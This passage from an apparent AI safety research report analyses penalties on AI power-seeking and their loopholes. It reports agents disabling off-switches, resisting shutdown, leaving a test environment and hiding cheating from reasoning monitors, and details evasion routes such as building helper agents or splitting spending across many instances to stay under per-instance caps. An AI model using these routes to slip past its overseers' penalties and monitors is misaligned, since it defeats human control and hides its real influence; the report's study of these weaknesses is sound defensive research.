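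This works only if the first robot gives up control. If it could shout "go south" and the second robot would obey, its best way of getting the red button pressed would be to shout. Its attainable utility would rise to 0.9 and the penalty would return, at 0.47. The second robot's program therefore has to be fixed early and be hard to change, because a helper that the first robot can reprogram is part of the first robot's power.

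The second robot is still somewhat constrained. If the only route crossed the red button, the first robot could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so its figure would rise towards 1 as the helper approached. Armstrong describes this as a shift from a rule against having the power to do something to a rule against doing it. He shows the difference by changing the auxiliary reward so that it triggers only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The helper can then cross the button, pausing for one extra turn so that the reward never triggers. The first robot still can't cross without a penalty, because while standing there it would be able to trigger the reward, even if it never did.

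An obvious repair is to include the helper's ability in the penalty, but this requires the designer to define in advance what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that the helper needn't be a robot. It could be a boulder that the first robot sets rolling. It makes no sense to ask how much of the auxiliary reward a boulder could attain if it tried, yet a robot with a fixed program has no more choice about its path than the boulder does.

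### Why the one-step baseline is weaker

With the one-step baseline, even the helper's remaining restrictions disappear. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so an agent that does nothing has a penalty of zero. Once the helper is active, the first robot can stand still forever without penalty, even if the helper walks onto the red button.

Only the steps that build the helper could still trigger a penalty, and Armstrong's example avoids that too. The first robot programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. During those two turns, the first robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its attainable utility doesn't change during construction.

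Turner and colleagues' remedy for delayed effects helps somewhat. If both branches of the comparison assume several further steps of inaction, and the first robot really is inactive, the hypothetical and real cases are the same, so the helper can't behave well in one and badly in the other. The penalty then works like the whole-episode version from the moment the helper exists. If the comparison assumes any other behaviour, the helper can watch for that behaviour, keep the figure steady while it sees it, and otherwise do as it pleases.

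### Penalties on lost power hold up better

A penalty can also apply when an agent becomes less able to get the auxiliary reward. Armstrong finds that building a helper doesn't defeat the purpose of this penalty under the whole-episode baseline.

Suppose the robot starts 15 steps from the red button, for an attainable utility of 0.21, and has to give its own legs to the helper. If the helper is independent, the first robot can no longer reach the button and its attainable utility falls to zero. It also falls to zero if the helper presses the button, because the reward is given only once. The first robot can avoid the penalty only by building a helper that would go to the red button if ordered, even if the robot never gives that order.

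A penalty on gains therefore favours helpers that the first robot can't control, while a penalty on losses favours helpers that it can. AUP penalises both, so avoiding the penalty takes a helper somewhere in between. In one of Armstrong's examples, the helper has to stay within 8 steps of the red button and take exactly 8 turns to reach it when ordered, however close it is. He compares this to carrying a bank card and little cash.

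This asymmetry is a problem for overseers who want to limit an AI system's power. They need the penalty on gains, which helpers mostly defeat. The penalty on losses is harder to defeat, but it only keeps the agent from becoming too weak.

### Lowering the figure without a helper

Armstrong's more general finding is that an agent can lower its attainable utility by restricting its own future actions, because attainable utility depends on what the agent could do in future. This doesn't require a second robot. If the robot locks its wheels so that it can't turn while moving, it can roll straight past the red button to the blue one. It is never one step from pressing the red button, because it can't turn to reach it.

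A penalty on changes in both directions would be 0.43 for this lock, because the lock destroys the robot's ability to reach the red button. The robot could avoid the penalty with a finer restriction, such as a timer that lets it turn only after a delay, adjusted at every point in the corridor so that reaching the red button would still take 8 turns.

These cases are harder to classify than a false reading because the robot really has given up something. Locking the wheels would be a good safety measure if only the red button mattered, but the button was meant to represent power in general. An agent that can't pursue the auxiliary goals but can pursue almost anything else has lowered its score much more than it has lowered its power.

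With one button, only one restriction is needed. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, and a helper or a timer would have to keep the attainable utilities for all of them steady at once. Armstrong accepts that this is a lot of constraints, but answers that a more capable agent also has many more actions for satisfying them, and that it doesn't need to reduce the penalty to zero. Anything useful the agent does will probably incur some penalty, so a helper is worth building whenever it makes the penalty smaller. That seems right as an argument about incentives, but it leaves open how much power an agent could hide this way when the auxiliary goals are numerous and varied.

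### Turner's repairs

Turner had found a similar loophole himself. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is survival. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, if the agent ever starts optimising for survival, limits it to its original lifespan. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same however much power it gained for its real task.

In 2020 he proposed replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward. He argued that agents seek power because it helps them achieve their goals. If the penalty measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, the agent can't increase that ability without also increasing the measure. The penalised agent maximises the task reward minus a penalty that is never negative, so it can never attain more penalised reward than task reward. Keeping the attainable task reward low therefore keeps the attainable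 penalised reward low as well.

This is a strong reply to the first version of Armstrong's trick. If the first robot had the blue button as its own auxiliary reward, its attainable utility would rise as the helper approached the button, because the robot would only have to wait. To prevent the rise, the helper would have to keep the button from being pressed, and then there would be no reason to build the helper.

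Turner made three further changes. The penalty ignores the reward that an action earns immediately, so the agent can collect rewards without paying for them. It charges only for increases, so an agent that uses up an opportunity or chooses a modest plan pays nothing. And it divides by what the agent would lose by waiting, instead of by its total ability:

Revised penalty(s, a) = λ × max(V(next state after a) − V(next state after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

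V and Q are now both for the task reward, and each V in the numerator is an expected value. To see the effect of the new scaling, suppose an agent is 5 steps from its goal, with a discount of 0.9 and an attainable utility of 0.59. One step towards the goal raises this to 0.66. The penalty for that step would be 0.11λ under the original scaling, but it is 1.11λ under the revised one, and the same holds at any distance until the agent collects its reward. The agent therefore always incurs a large penalty for following its best plan, even when each step changes its abilities only slightly. Turner wanted this because a very capable agent might prevent its own shutdown through a series of steps that each change very little.

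He also suggested choosing λ by starting with a very high value and lowering it gradually until the agent did something useful. This is safe if the penalty is much larger for catastrophic plans than for reasonable ones, for example ten times as large, because the agent will then adopt a reasonable plan first. He said experiments would have to determine whether the revised penalty has this property in rich environments.

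### What Turner conceded

The revised penalty still compares each action with one step of inaction, and Turner acknowledged that this leaves it open to Armstrong's objection. After the agent has created a helper, it can do nothing and incur no penalty, whatever the helper does.

The agent can also build the helper without incurring a penalty. Suppose it can finish the helper on turn 10. It programs the helper to hold both of them still for one turn if it is finished on time, and to start work immediately if the agent pauses and finishes it on turn 11. Either way, the work starts on turn 11, so building and waiting lead to the same attainable utility and the penalty is zero. The agent can do the same at each stage of construction. Using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary reward doesn't prevent this, because the trick makes the two attainable utilities equal without making either of them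 low.

Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong that an agent can undermine AUP if it can add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions, but he was not ready to give up on the approach. He wrote that critics had declared AUP doomed several times before, and each time the flaw had turned out to be a fixable design choice. He took this flaw's survival through all his other repairs as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix. That record is some reason for optimism, but the earlier flaws concerned how the penalty compared states. This one follows from defining power by an agent's future options, so a better comparison may not fix it.

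By the time of his AXRP interview, Turner was less hopeful about using such penalties on very advanced AI, mostly for other reasons. Even if someone found a reliable way to limit how much impact an AI could have, he expected competing firms to each raise the limit a little further until one of them went too far. He also thought the approach didn't address whether a trained system would adopt the objective its designers wrote down.

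He later put a stronger warning on his AUP essays. He now considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as a specification of an agent's goal. During training, a reward signal works more like a learning rate for each piece of data, determining how strongly an episode changes the network. It does not specify what goal, if any, the network ends up pursuing.

### Holtman's contrary expectation

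Similar penalties might instead encourage agents to build helpers that people can stop. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol car production, and loses 2 for each one it makes after that. Electric cars always earn 1 point. The agent can also build a second petrol car line, and for the same price it can have the line run by a subagent that responds to a stop signal or by one that doesn't.

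Holtman first makes the agent indifferent to the button, so that it has no reason to lobby against it. This also makes the agent indifferent to whether the subagents it builds can be stopped. He then adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent's ability to earn rewards under the post-button rules falls below a set level. With the penalty, the agent builds only stoppable subagents, because after the button press its own line would earn 10 per step from electric cars, but an unstoppable petrol line would lose 20.

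The protection covers only what the reward function measures. If the second line made petrol engines instead of whole cars, the agent would have no reason to make that line stoppable, because the post-button rules count only finished cars.

A companion paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), extends the penalty to a large set of alternative goals, which makes it resemble AUP. Holtman expects that in an uncertain world with limited resources, this penalty would lead an agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. An agent that doesn't know which goals it will have to serve later gets more use out of a helper that takes new instructions. Holtman doesn't prove this, and notes that models in which agents build other agents quickly become complicated. He also cites game-theoretic arguments that, in some competitive situations,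 an agent can win by creating a helper that nobody can stop.

The apparent disagreement between Holtman and Armstrong arises because they describe different penalties. Holtman's penalises the agent for losing flexibility, and Armstrong also finds that penalising lost ability favours obedient helpers. Turner's revised penalty applies only to gains, so it gives up this protection and relies on the agent's own goal to provide it. Even if a helper obeys the agent, people can stop it through the agent only if the agent passes on their orders.

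### What carries over to trained networks

Armstrong's robot plans perfectly, knows exactly how its world works and can write any program into its helper. His argument shows which behaviour would score best, but not that training would produce it. Training can reinforce helper-building only if a network builds a helper and scores better for it. A network learning by trial and error is unlikely to build by chance a helper that waits exactly two turns or watches for a particular policy. But a language model that can already write code and knows how its overseers calculate the penalty could design one deliberately.

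Turner's warning about rewards both weakens and strengthens Armstrong's argument. If a penalty mainly shapes habits, a trained network may become cautious and never search for loopholes, which is a better outcome than Armstrong's argument suggests. But those habits come from the situations that training covered. If no helper parts were available in training, the penalty has given the network no reason to avoid building helpers later, and we can't use Turner's inequality between the two rewards to predict what it will do.

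Outside the grid, nobody can calculate attainable utility exactly for an agent with a web browser and a company email account, so developers would have to train a second network to estimate it. An agent could then get a low reading without Armstrong's careful balancing, by acting through any helper that the estimator failed to recognise as a source of power.

The parts of the argument that don't depend on perfect planning carry over best. A metric tied to one agent can miss processes that the agent has started, and a penalty measured against one step of inaction doesn't cover effects that continue on their own. The office agent from earlier could set up a monthly order with a supplier and then give up its administrator rights in the purchasing system. Its permission score would drop from 9 to 0, and it could no longer order anything else. But the equipment it wanted would keep arriving, and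 its activity log for the next month would be empty. To find the order, an overseer would have to compare the firm's purchases with those from before the agent arrived, which amounts to using the whole-episode baseline.

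## Why measuring each instance separately misses joint power

Armstrong's robot had to build its helper from spare parts. Getting helpers is easier for a language model agent, because its operator, and sometimes the agent itself, can start more instances of the same model. Each instance's power is measured separately, so a limit on each measurement doesn't limit the group's joint power.

### Switches that add up

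Suppose an overseer limits every instance to 3 bits of empowerment, and ten instances each control two on/off switches that nobody else can change. Each instance can produce four combinations, which is 2 bits, so it is within the limit. Together they can produce 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, which is 20 bits. Each additional instance adds 2 bits to the joint total while staying within its own limit.

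Here the overseer could fix the metric by adding up the readings, because 10 × 2 = 20. Bits add correctly when the parts don't interact. Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes this an axiom of its measure of human power, requiring a person's power over two unconnected situations to equal the sum of their power over each.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* defines effective empowerment as an average over the situations an agent meets. Pooling logs from a thousand similar copies, with each copy treated as a separate run, would therefore give about the same reading as one copy's log, rather than the sum of all the copies' readings.

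### A door that needs two instances

Suppose two instances each choose 0 or 1, and a door opens only if their choices differ. If either instance chooses at random, the door opens half the time whatever the other does, so the other has zero bits of influence over it. But if they agree on a plan, they can open or shut the door at will, which is 1 bit of influence. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses the same arrangement as its standard example of synergy, meaning information that the parts carry only together.

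Suppose a payment system pays an invoice only if its reference number matches the one on a purchase order. One instance writes invoices and another writes orders. If one picks its number at random, the other can't affect the chance of a match, but together they can decide whether the firm pays.

Adding up the readings doesn't help here, because each one is zero. Testing larger subsets doesn't help either. If a door opens only when an odd number of ten instances choose 1, any nine of them have zero bits of influence over the door as long as the tenth chooses 0 or 1 at random.

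### The same door counted twice

The zero readings depend on the assumption that the other instance chooses at random. If the overseer instead assumes that the other instance stays idle at 0, each instance fully controls the door and its reading is 1 bit. The readings then add up to 2 bits instead of 0. The correct total is 1 bit, because there is only one door.

Published methods make different assumptions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over what the other agent is expected to do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as noise when it computes each reading, but holds them at zero when an agent chooses its next move. In the simplest case, its formula becomes:

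Reading = ½ log₂(1 + own signal / (sensor noise + everyone else's signal))

Adding instances can lower each one's measured power while raising the group's. An instance that pushes on some quantity with a signal strength of 1, against sensor noise of 1, has a measured power of 0.5 bits. If nine more instances push on the same quantity, each reading falls to 0.07 bits, and the ten readings add up to only 0.69. But signal strength grows with the square of the push, so if all ten push in step, their combined signal strength is 10² = 100. Measured as one actor, they have 3.3 bits of power.

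Adding up permission counts overstates joint power instead. Ten instances that administer the same code repository score 9 each, or 90 in total, although together they hold only the permissions that each already has. If the overseer raises the cap on the total to 90 so that this team can work, ten instances that administer ten different repositories will also pass.

The two errors can also cancel. Suppose two instances follow the same coin flip when they set a lamp, but make independent choices about the door. Each instance's logged actions carry 1 bit about the lamp and none about the door. The readings sum to the correct total of 2 bits, but the sum counts the lamp twice and leaves out the door.

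Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate these effects. For two sources:

Joint information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four parts, so the split depends on how one defines redundancy, and researchers disagree about that. Griffith and Koch show that for two unconnected wires that each carry their own bit, one measure based on Williams and Beer's work gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, when both should be zero. A cap on joint power needs only the total on the left, which doesn't depend on the definition.

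### Splitting a vote

Voting theory has a more developed account of how splitting affects measured power. The Shapley–Shubik index is the chance that a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one when voters join in random order. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues study a voter who divides its votes between two identities.

In one of their examples, three voters have two votes each and a motion needs five. Each voter's power index is 1/3. If one voter splits into two identities with one vote each, the two identities' indices add up to 1/6. They can still vote together, so the voter can do everything it could before, but its measured power has halved. If the motion needs six votes, the same split raises the total to 1/2, and if it needs four, the total stays at 1/3.

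Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting a voter in two can at most double the combined index, but can reduce it by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of voters. They were mainly concerned with voters who want a higher index, perhaps because it determines their payoff. An agent under a power cap wants a lower one, and the proof gives much weaker protection against that. The choice of index also matters. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) finds that when several large voters split at once, their combined Shapley–Shubik index can't exceed twice their share of the votes. No such limit exists for the Banzhaf index, the other standard measure.

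### Which instances form one actor

An overseer who wants to measure joint power first has to decide whose power to combine. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A home assistant starts 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to survey nearby access points. The household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time anyone investigates, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out how many separate actors were involved.

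Grouping instances by their weights, the learned numbers that define a model, would combine copies that work for thousands of unrelated customers and miss a team of models built by different companies. Grouping by operator would catch that team if one firm runs it, but would also put a large firm's payroll and customer service agents under the same cap even if they never affect the same thing.

Measuring communication seems more promising, but instances can coordinate without communicating. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 instances each propose a whole number so that their total would match a hidden target. The instances didn't know the group's size or see each other's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target,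 so they need to take different roles.

Riedl found synergy even with plain instructions. When he gave each instance a persona, the instances settled into distinct habits, such as consistently guessing low. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their roles complemented each other in pursuit of the target. A message log would have been empty in every version. The tests are direct evidence that coordination doesn't require communication, but only indirect evidence about power, because they measure how well the guesses jointly predict later results, not how much the group could change.

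Arbel and colleagues group AI systems by shared goals, which they infer from the systems' behavior. They illustrate why with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's wrongdoing won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did and hand over her own assets. AI instances with a shared goal could get around a per-instance cap in a similar way. One instance could take on all the work that triggers a review and pass its unspent budget to the others before overseers stop it.

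Goals are hard to observe, though, and instances that behave alike may have different ones. Arbel and colleagues suggest that at least some models care about their copies. They cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models resisted shutdown more when told in the prompt that the computer held the only copy of the model. But a change in wording can affect a model for other reasons, so this result seems weak grounds for treating all copies as one actor.

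Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which would hold money and computing power and could act only with a digital certificate. AI systems running an A-corp would risk losing its assets if they shared the certificate with systems that had other goals, so the paper expects each A-corp to come to act as a single actor with coherent goals. An overseer could then cap the A-corp's budget, and starting more instances would not raise it. But the overseer would need rules, like those for related companies, to link A-corps run by the same group. The cap would also miss any influence gained without spending any of that budget.

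### Computing joint power

van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, give a formula that handles both the switches and the door:

Joint empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all joint ways of choosing actions, of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′)

This measure applies the earlier empowerment formula to the combined actions of all n agents. It gives 20 bits for the switches and 1 bit for the door, and is never lower than any single agent's empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues used it as a training bonus to make simulated agents respond better to each other.

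The formula assumes perfect coordination. If the ten instances with two switches each work for ten different customers, the formula still gives 20 bits, although no one can choose among the million combinations. Joint empowerment is therefore an upper bound on the instances' power, and an overseer needs a model of how well they can coordinate to know how close they are to it.

Copies can also fail to coordinate. Two copies with the same prompt and no randomness always make the same choice, so the door never opens. Riedl and Rosas (2026) make the general point in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information. A measure of effective empowerment would give ten such copies no more bits than one, even if each copy spends $100, for a total of $1,000.

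The calculation also grows quickly with the number of instances and steps. Ten instances with five possible actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions in one step, and about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences over three steps. Real groups can be far larger, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents. Van der Heiden and colleagues avoid listing the combinations by training neural networks to estimate a lower bound. A lower bound is reasonable for a bonus but errs on the unsafe side for a cap, because the group can exceed the limit while the estimate stays below it.

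A safe upper bound is much easier to calculate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an agent with |A| available actions over T steps can have at most T × log₂|A| bits of empowerment, and n instances together can have at most n times that. Ten instances that each make one on/off choice can't exceed 10 bits, however well they coordinate. For language models the bound is too loose to be useful, because a single message of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows about 1,661 bits.

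Splitting the total into redundant, unique and synergistic parts is harder still. Riedl and Rosas say the full decomposition is infeasible for six or more sources, and list shortcuts such as analysing every group of three and combining the results. Riedl's experiments relied partly on pairs and groups of three. This may be good enough for an ordinary team, but in the ten-instance door example, the reading is zero for every group of three. Training that favours low readings could favour arrangements of that kind.

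### Groups of people

Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that the collective power of any group could be defined by how well its members can attain collective goals together. They have groups of humans in mind and don't develop the idea. It could apply equally to groups of instances, but the number of groups to measure grows quickly, since ten instances can form 1,023 groups and thirty can form more than a billion.

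The suggestion also shows how a metric of human power could miss a loss. Suppose two people control the door and can be sure of getting it into the position they want by coordinating over the phone, until an AI system cuts the line. If the metric assumes that each person's partner chooses at random, neither person's measured power changes, because the metric already assigned each of them only a 50 percent chance of getting that position.

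### Deliberate splitting and ordinary parallel work

Suppose each instance can spend at most $100. A firm uses 40 instances to refund 40 customers $80 each, one instance per customer. An agent that needs $3,200 of equipment starts 40 instances and has each buy $80 worth. Only the agent is gaming the cap, but the metric records $80 for every instance in both cases. Adding up the spending would show that each group spent $3,200, but not why there were 40 instances.

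Changing the cap could help tell the two cases apart, as with the office agent's requests to its colleagues. If the overseer lowers the cap to $40, the refunds stall, because each customer is still owed $80 and has only one instance. The equipment buyer starts 80 instances and carries on. The arithmetic shows that splitting would get past a per-instance limit, but none of the work on groups described here changes the cap to test whether current models split their work for that reason.

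An agent might start dividing work among instances for speed. This can also turn into gaming if a penalty on each instance's measured power then reinforces the habit.

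## Experiments that penalise an agent's power or train against a monitor

Researchers have penalised agents' power in small gridworlds and text games, and have trained language models against monitors that read their reasoning. These experiments show fairly well whether a penalty lowers the metric it targets, but much less about whether the agent's influence then shifts elsewhere, because almost none gave the agent a way to exert influence that the metric did not count.

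### Five grids and an off-switch

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty on changes in what an agent could attain, in five small grids. Each grid tests for one kind of bad behaviour. In Options, the direct route to the goal permanently pushes a crate into a corner. In Damage, the direct route runs into a person. In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the bad behaviour is putting the vase back afterwards. In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should let it arrive.

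The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers deducted 2 points for bad behaviour in their evaluation, but the agent never saw that deduction. They compared the full method with versions that changed one design choice, with an unpenalised agent, and with relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

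| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | None |
| AUP that looks only one step ahead | Correction |
| AUP that penalises only losses of ability | Correction |
| AUP with the whole-episode inaction baseline | Offset |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The two failures in Offset come closest to gaming, though they are borderline under the definition used so far. Both agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which the whole-episode baseline encourages. The reading was accurate, because breaking the vase did return the agents' abilities to what they would have been if the agents had done nothing, but putting it back served only to lower the penalty.

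Nor did these agents discover the trick by trial and error, since they planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

The Correction level shows that the one-step comparison handles delayed effects poorly. The agent that used this comparison disabled the switch whenever the penalty weight λ was at most 1. Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020) explains the cutoff. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the level, which incurs a penalty of about λ. Above λ = 1, the penalty exceeds the reward, so the agent appeared obedient only because it had given up on the task and had no reason to touch the switch.

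Turner then tried his revised penalty, which penalises the agent for becoming better able to pursue its own task. The agent now disabled the switch only when λ was at most 0.125. This version adds no penalty for finishing the level, so the agent is deterred by the penalty on the steps leading there. Each step along the best route incurs a penalty of about λ, and at 0.125 eight such steps would cancel the whole reward of 1. The cutoff therefore depends on the number of steps the task takes, so the same λ can't be assumed safe for other tasks. Turner presented the result as a sanity check on one small level.

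None of the five grids includes a helper or colleague who might do the agent a favour. The experiments tested whether the penalty produces cautious behaviour and whether it creates perverse incentives, but not whether it leads the agent to shift its influence elsewhere.

Turner reported in his 2022 thesis that AUP also worked in SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to simple rules. The method added little overhead and did not reduce performance on the intended task. The SafeLife experiments measured side effects, meaning damage the task did not require. An agent can do very little damage while keeping a great deal of power or passing its influence to something else, so these experiments did not test displacement either.

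### Power scores in text games

In text games, an agent can gain money, allies and weapons. Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 such games with more than 572,000 scenes, in 2023. At each choice, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, and annotations record what each action does. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues reran the original penalty on ten of the games and compared it with a newer method.

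The benchmark scores power in four units, which cover the character's physical impact, economic impact, effect on well-being and direct social influence:

Power score = the average over playthroughs of the sum over scenes of (physical + money + well-being + social)

The benchmark defines power as an ability to influence the world, but this score adds up what the character did, so in this report's terms it measures influence rather than power. Because the score is a running total, an agent that reaches an ending in half as many scenes could halve it without acting any more gently in each scene.

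The original penalty, called an artificial conscience, works during training. A classifier predicts how immoral each action is, how much it harms others' well-being and how much power it involves. If a prediction exceeds a cutoff, the method subtracts a fixed amount from the value the agent assigns to that action. The newer method leaves training alone and mixes two sets of preferences when the agent plays:

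Chance of an action = (1 − α) × the agent's own probability + α × a classifier's probability

In the results below, points are a percentage of those available, and a power score of 100 is the average for an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Trained with the penalty | 27.7 | 106.3 |
| Trained for points, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96.4 |
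| Trained for points, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 87.9 |
| Llama 2, prompted to play | 12.8 | 101.0 |
| Llama 2, prompted to play ethically | 12.4 | 99.4 |

The training penalty removed about 90 percent of the unpenalised agent's gain in power score over random play, while keeping about 89 percent of its advantage in points. Steering with α = 0.5 lowered the power score further but kept only about a fifth of the points advantage. At α = 1, the classifier chooses every action, and the agent's points are no better than random.

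Steering probably lowers the agent's performance partly because the classifiers are inaccurate. Actions that involve power are rare in the games, and the published accuracy figures for the newer method's classifiers imply that only about 11 to 30 percent of the actions they flag for one of the four kinds of power really involve it. Steering therefore often turns the agent away from harmless moves.

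The Llama 2 rows show that a low power score does not necessarily indicate restraint. Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, scored about 100 for power because it played about as well as chance. A monitor that used only the power score would rate it slightly better than the penalised agent, which earned more than twice as many points.

The penalised agent could have learned to game its classifier, since it trained against the classifier's predictions for 50,000 steps on each game. But the power scores in the table come from separate annotations of the scenes. If the agent had merely learned which powerful actions the classifier overlooks, its annotated score would have stayed high. The fall from 163.7 to 106.3 is therefore good evidence that the penalty reduced the agent's influence within the game. Steering can't be used to test for gaming, because it began after the agent had finished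 training, when the agent could no longer adapt.

Other harmful behaviour fell along with power. The penalised agent committed fewer violations than the unpenalised one in all ten categories that Mujtaba and colleagues tracked, including deception, killing, theft and spying. But the artificial conscience also penalised immoral actions, so this doesn't isolate the effect of penalising power, and an agent penalised only for power might have lied more.

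There is some reason to suspect this. When Mujtaba and colleagues compared steered agents, those with more power also killed, physically harmed and stole more, but tended to deceive and spy less. They think this is because the games' menus often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence. In the agent trained with the penalty, spying fell by about 15 percent, the least of any violation, while killing fell by 37 percent. These differences are only suggestive, because scores varied greatly between games, and with ten games the researchers could not establish statistically that even their own steering had reduced spying.

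Influence might also shift among the four kinds of power. In an experiment by Mujtaba and colleagues, an agent that could see the true annotations minimised one attribute at a time. When it targeted one of the four kinds of power, that kind's score fell to 47 on average, but total power fell only to about 89. If the four kinds count equally and the other three stay at 100, the total should be about 87. The untargeted kinds therefore seem to have hardly changed, although the total varied too much between targets to rule out a modest shift.

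That comparison partly tests whether the agent shifts from one measured channel to another. It can't detect a shift into unmeasured channels, because the agent can only choose from prewritten actions and the scores cover only what the annotators noticed. The social score does count direct influence on other characters, which a spending ledger would not record. But an office agent can write any message to anyone, and nobody has labelled its options in advance.

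### Estimating empowerment in language model agents

Real agents need a metric that works without labels for every action. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* offers one called EELMA, which estimates effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual actions carry about the future, from text records of what it saw and did. Neural networks learn to recognise later observations in two ways, once with knowledge of the agent's latest action and once without. The difference gives the reading:

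Reading ≈ the average of log₂ [chance of the later observation, given the situation and action / chance given the situation alone]

If knowing which link an agent clicked makes the page it ends up on twice as predictable, that click contributes 1 bit.

The researchers checked the estimates in two games small enough to calculate the true values. In one, agents moved around a grid with boxes, and in the other, the Tower of Hanoi, they moved disks between rods. Rank correlations between EELMA's estimates and the true values were 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the situations in the same order. EELMA also kept working when the researchers described the same situation in different words, while simple counting did much worse because it treats each wording as a new state.

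The empowerment readings also correlated with task performance. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance fell too. On three of four groups of simulated websites, rank correlations between empowerment and task reward were 0.83 to 0.94.

This helps EELMA measure capability but makes it a poor basis for penalising power. An agent that understands its surroundings and carries out its plans gets a high reading whether it is fixing a shopping site or taking it over. Penalising high readings would favour the agent that no longer reasons. It would also favour one that can reason but holds back, because EELMA, like other metrics of exercised influence, uses only the agent's behaviour.

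On the fourth group of websites, which involved shopping, empowerment had no clear relationship with reward, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5 did badly but had a fairly high empowerment reading. In 40 percent of its runs, it had left the simulated site for external websites, such as the real Reddit. The researchers regard the reading as artificially inflated, which is right if the aim is to predict task success. But if the aim is to monitor power, the metric should register an agent leaving its test environment.

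A customer service test produced a less useful exception. All the models failed almost every retail task, but the smallest ones had higher effective empowerment readings than the larger ones. The smallest models invented a variety of invalid commands, and each command returned a different error message, so their actions predicted what they saw next. A cap on effective empowerment would therefore have stopped the least capable agents.

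EELMA did better at spotting a single important action. On a shopping administration site, the researchers removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects approximation error. Most of the difference came from the password, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access.

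This makes EELMA more promising as a monitor that alerts a person to a jump in access than as a penalty. No agent in this study was trained or selected for a low reading, so the study did not test for gaming or displacement. The paper cautions that optimising for empowerment can encourage gaming, and that the measure misses indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

Turner and colleagues note that Amodei and others considered penalising empowerment in 2016 as a way to avoid side effects, but object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. An agent that can only press a button or leave it alone has at most 1 bit of empowerment per step, whether the button rings a bell or shuts down a power station.

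### When a monitor's verdict enters the reward

Experiments on reasoning monitors study training pressure more directly, though they don't measure power. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises these flags, their number may fall because the model behaves better or only because its reasoning reveals less. Ngo and colleagues expected the same ambiguity from feedback on power-seeking.

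The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why developers might avoid grading a model's reasoning directly during training. When training rewards the model's outputs for looking harmless, the outputs stop showing an intention to misbehave, but the reasoning, if ungraded, may still show one.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI included a monitor's verdict in the reward of a model that was learning to code. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but the monitor caught much less of it. This is strong evidence that a learning system can evade a monitor in the way the formal models predict for a penalised proxy. It is only indirect evidence about influence, because the experiment measured cheating on programming tasks.

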